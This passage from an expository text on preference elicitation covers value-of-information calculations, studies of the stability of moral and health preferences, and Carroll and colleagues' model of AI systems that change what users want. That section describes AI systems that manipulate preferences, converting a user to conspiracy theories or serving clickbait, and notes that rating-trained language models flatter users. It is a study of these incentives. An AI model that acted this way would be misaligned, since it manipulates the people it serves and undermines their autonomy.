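Patients say yes with probability 0.4, so the question is worth 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.3p) = 0.08 − 0.12p. The value falls to zero at p = 2/3, and above that the system should ignore the answer. A system that wrongly assumed p = 0 would still follow the answer, and at p = 1 would do 0.04 worse than one that never asked. Asking twice on the same day doesn't help, but asking closer to the outcome does, because it leaves less time for a change.

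In the last case, the question changes the patients' utilities. Suppose the interviewer describes life with the disability so warmly that every patient's u permanently rises by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. Everyone whose original u was at least 0.5 now says yes. The question is worth 0.075 by the patients' original utilities, the same as with a bias of 0.1, and 0.12 by their new ones. If the description raised u by 0.5, the question would be worth −0.045 by the original utilities and 0.28 by the new ones. More data about the patients could not show which figure to use.

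| Departure | Value of the question | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | – |
| Random errors at rate e | 0.08 − 0.26e | Repeating the question |
| Unknown overstatement b | 0.08 − b²/2 | Measuring the bias |
| Fresh draw with known probability p | 0.08 − 0.12p, or 0 if p is above 2/3 | Asking later |
| Question raises u by c | 0.08 − c²/2 by the original utilities, more than 0.08 by the new ones | Neutral wording |

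### Which patient should get the kidney?

The most direct way to test stability is to ask people the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, they recruited 82 people online and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Each session contained 60 scenarios, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

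Participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time in the three scenarios with an obvious answer, and 12 to 14% of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six scenarios the same way every time. In the smaller study, which had 19 participants and simpler descriptions, participants departed from their usual choice 10% of the time in the one scenario that really divided them.

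Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one scenario. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weight each person gave each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the controversial scenarios, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This agrees with the logistic response model, in which mistakes are more likely between close options, but the difference in scores accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in stability.

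They also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. When the researchers simulated someone who followed one fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89%. The difficulty of fitting a model to 60 answers could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

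### A larger study, and two explanations

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with eight features and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated scenarios 6 to 20% of the time, again more often when the choice was hard. The people who dropped out or failed attention checks were probably less careful, so the rate in an ordinary survey may be higher.

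The differences between sessions showed some sign of real change in preferences as well as noise. Models fitted to a person's sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12. The study lasted no more than about two weeks, so it did not measure how much preferences change over the months or years that matter for many medical decisions.

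Keswani and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. In two of the groups, which had 196 people combined, participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case a system should trust their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would predict, which would make the later answers better. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

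Instability made people harder to predict. For each participant, the researchers trained a small neural network on some of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also generally got worse as more questions passed after training.

### Health and money

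Outside moral choice, individuals' measured preferences often change between tests while the group average stays similar. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) measured health preferences twice, two weeks apart, in 220 German adults. Participants ranked nine aspects of health, such as pain and loneliness, and then rated how much each mattered compared with the top one. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times, but the sample's average utilities were similar.

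A health service can use such averages to set one policy for everyone, but a system that advises one patient needs individual results, and these were poor. The final step places the worst health state relative to death and full health, which sets the scale for all the other numbers. The agreement between a person's two answers at this step was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. When asked directly whether the worst state was better or worse than death, most people made the same choice both times. The choice was more reliable than the number, which supports systems that ask for choices.

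Standard gambles did better in a small Lebanese study. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people valued health states again after three to four weeks. The average value changed by only 0.009, and agreement was 0.67 on the same kind of scale. This suggests little drift but is not evidence about bias, because the two sets of answers would agree just as well if the certainty effect had inflated every answer by 0.1 in both interviews.

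Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of attitudes to risk from 579,114 people. People's reports of how willing they were to take risks, or how often they took them, were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tasks. Agreement between the measures was low. The standard gamble resembles the behavioural tasks, since it infers preferences from risky choices. But a stable self-report is not necessarily a better guide to decisions, because someone may describe herself as cautious every year and still gamble.

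Some of this instability is measurement error, which averaging can reduce. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) reports low reliability for three measures of attitudes to uncertainty, so its third experiment repeats each measurement several times in a session and averages the answers. If single answers from two occasions correlate at 0.5 and the errors are independent, averages of four answers from each occasion should correlate at 0.8. Averaging within a session would not remove errors that affect the whole session, such as the effect of a bad mood.

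### When adaptive questions lose their advantage

Unstable preferences are an extra problem for systems that base each question on earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two such systems with one that chose questions at random. One adaptive system chose the pair of options for which its current model's prediction was least certain, and the other was Bayesian and chose questions by information gain. Each simulated person weighed 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions.

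While preferences stayed fixed, both adaptive systems predicted people's other choices better than random questioning did. The researchers then changed the simulated person's preferences after 10, 20 or 30 answers. With five features, the Bayesian system recovered well, overtaking random questioning within 20 further questions on average even when the preferences changed completely. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both adaptive systems had chosen their earlier questions to refine estimates of the old preferences. They often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse.

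The Bayesian system kept its advantage even with a lot of noise when the noise came from errors in comparing two options and the person's weights stayed fixed. If the weights varied from one question to the next, the advantage disappeared at almost every level of noise. It also shrank or vanished when the person used a very different kind of rule from the one the system assumed, such as a series of if-then tests instead of a weighted sum.

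A designer who expects preferences to change during questioning can discard the first few answers or give more weight to recent ones, as Keswani and colleagues suggest. But this would make the results worse for someone whose later answers reflect fatigue. The simulations also tested how well a system could predict 1,000 other choices, which requires fairly complete knowledge of the person's preferences. A system that asks three questions before one treatment decision needs to know much less, and preferences have less time to change.

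### Systems that change what people want

A question's wording alone can shift people's answers. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers showed people two paths for a vehicle and asked some "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The longer question significantly changed the pattern of answers, but not to the pattern the researchers intended. Designers may therefore influence users without being able to predict how.

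An assistant that works with someone for months has many more opportunities to influence her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the standard model of sequential decisions to cover this. In an assistance game, the person's parameter θ is unknown but fixed. In their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, θ is part of the changing state, and the next situation s′ and the next θ′ both depend on what the machine does:

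T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. A designer has to decide which reward function counts before the machine can maximise anything.

One option is to score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores +100. The total is positive by the third step, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also proved a general result for cases with two reward functions, where the person can switch from the first to the second but not back. If the long-run average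 reward after the switch is higher than any achievable without switching, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch.

Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences has two faults, though it might seem to remove this incentive. First, if Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will try to keep him one, even if he starts to change his mind. Second, the system may change someone's preferences to satisfy the old ones. For example, suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored outcomes by his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

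Planning fewer steps ahead does not reliably fix the problem either. A system that considers only one step would not convert Bob, because the first exposure scores −100. But it would show people clickbait, which gets a good reaction now and damages their trust later. A system that planned further ahead could take that damage into account.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each had a serious weakness.

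| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Ignores objections made earlier |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Cannot value improvements that only the system could bring |
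| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Limits planning and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

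They compare recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to the first of these objectives, and language models trained on people's ratings of finished replies to the second. The second resemblance may help to explain why such models flatter their users.

*ParetoUD* is their own proposal. A plan is acceptable only if every reward function the person could end up with rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks an acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan can improve on under one of these functions without doing worse under another. In the earlier case, a leading question raises a patient's u from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose the clinic would prescribe B if the system did nothing. Final reward favours asking the question and then giving treatment A. ParetoUD rejects that plan because A is worth only 0.5 under the patient's original utilities. But it would accept a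 new treatment with a 65% chance of the best outcome, which is worth 0.65 whatever she thinks of the disability.

### Replies to the eight objectives

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always meets its standard. This slightly misdescribes the rule, since inaction always passes the first test but fails the second whenever another plan is better by at least one reward function and worse by none. Their practical worry is still justified, because a tutor or therapist could hardly do the job if every possible future version of the client could veto a plan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

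Kanwal and Tran consider influence normal and unavoidable, and propose limits on it. Their model separates beliefs from preferences, which helps to distinguish a patient who has learned a fact about her illness from one whose values have changed. It also separates the machine's actions from the way the designers present information and ask questions, so that both can count as causes of change. The system then maximises an estimate of the person's well-being within several limits. One restricts conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, and another requires that she should not later reject what happened.

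The second limit has the same problem as final reward, because Bob would approve of his conversion in hindsight. The framework does not depend on his approval alone, since its other limits are meant to prevent manipulation. But designers would still have to decide how much conflict or influence to permit, and the paper sketches the problem without providing a working system.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the criticism to whole societies. It argues that a system can assume stable values either by adopting a fixed list of them or by treating a user's current preferences as its target. The second kind of system doesn't allow for how the user or society will change, though it may look adaptive.

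### What elicitation can absorb

Much instability has little effect on decisions, because mistakes near the threshold do the patient little harm. In the kidney studies, people were nearly always consistent when the answer was clear, which suggests that real instability often occurs near the threshold.

The defence is weaker when the person answering does not bear the consequences. Boerstler and colleagues point out that patients care which of them is chosen, even though a participant may be indifferent between them. It is also hard to tell how close a choice was. The 2025 study measured difficulty with weights that shrink when a person answers erratically, so a careless participant would seem to find every choice hard. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by putting all participants' weights on the same scale.

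A system can also include drift in its model, as Boutilier suggested in 2002. Suppose the clinic can switch a patient between treatments every month, and each month there is a 20% chance that her utility changes to a new draw from the prior. After a yes, her expected utility for the intermediate outcome is 0.8. Without further questions, this falls to 0.74 after one month, 0.69 after two and just under 0.6 after five, when the system would return to treatment B. Counting only the current month's treatment, the value of asking again rises from 0.036 after one month to 0.065 after two. If asking reduces utility by 0.05, the system should ask again after two months.

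Simulations show why recommendation systems need to keep checking users' preferences. A system that shows people only what they used to like gets little evidence that they now like something else. In *PEARL* (2026), the preferences of three quarters of the users gradually reversed over the first three rounds and then stayed fixed. A system that kept trying different options overtook one that always chose what looked best, and was 3.6 points ahead after ten rounds. *PREFER* (2026) reports a similar result for summaries of product reviews. Both versions of its system were slow to follow a change in the user's interests, but the one that varied its selections at random adapted better.

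### Telling noise from change

Modelling drift requires a realistic estimate of how often preferences change, which a single retest cannot provide. Suppose 26% of patients change their answer about the 0.6 threshold after two weeks. They may have fixed utilities and a 15% error rate, in which case the question is worth 0.040 and the clinic should repeat it on the same day. Or they may answer without error but have a 54% chance of a new utility after two weeks, in which case the question is worth only 0.015 and the clinic should ask it nearer the time of treatment.

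Repeating the question within a session, as well as two weeks later, can separate answering errors from changes in utility. If 18% of patients change their answer within an hour, the error rate is about 10%. The remaining 8 percentage points of the 26% who change over two weeks then imply a 25% chance of a fresh utility in that time, and the question is worth 0.030. The larger kidney studies repeated scenarios within and between sessions, so their data could support this kind of estimate. It still assumes that errors are independent, and it would understate the error rate if patients remembered their first answer.

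The other two departures require different data. To find a bias, researchers have to compare answers with something outside the interview, such as how patients feel once they live with the outcome. To find changes caused by the questions, they have to randomly assign people to different wordings, or to no questions, and compare their later choices. Measuring an assistant's influence also requires a comparison group without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues assumed in their models that all these effects were already known, and still found no objective without a serious fault.

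### Whose preferences count

The drift calculation used the patient's utility at the time of the outcome to evaluate treatment. If her utility when she answered should be used instead, later changes do not matter and the question is worth 0.08 for any value of p.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order some. Ordering the food respects her present wishes but makes her earlier request pointless, while refusing gives her past self authority over her present self. If the assistant has spent the weeks in between soothing her worries about her health, it is also partly responsible for her latest instruction.

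A system can ask people in advance how it should handle changes in their preferences. A patient might want her doctors to follow her later views if they come from living with a disability, but not if they come from a persuasive description of it. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent preferences about changes of preference, while Kanwal and Tran use them to set the limits on influence. The patient's answer may depend on how the question is worded, or change later. The clinic can ask her again if the treatment is reversible, but before an irreversible treatment somebody has to decide which of her preferences to follow.
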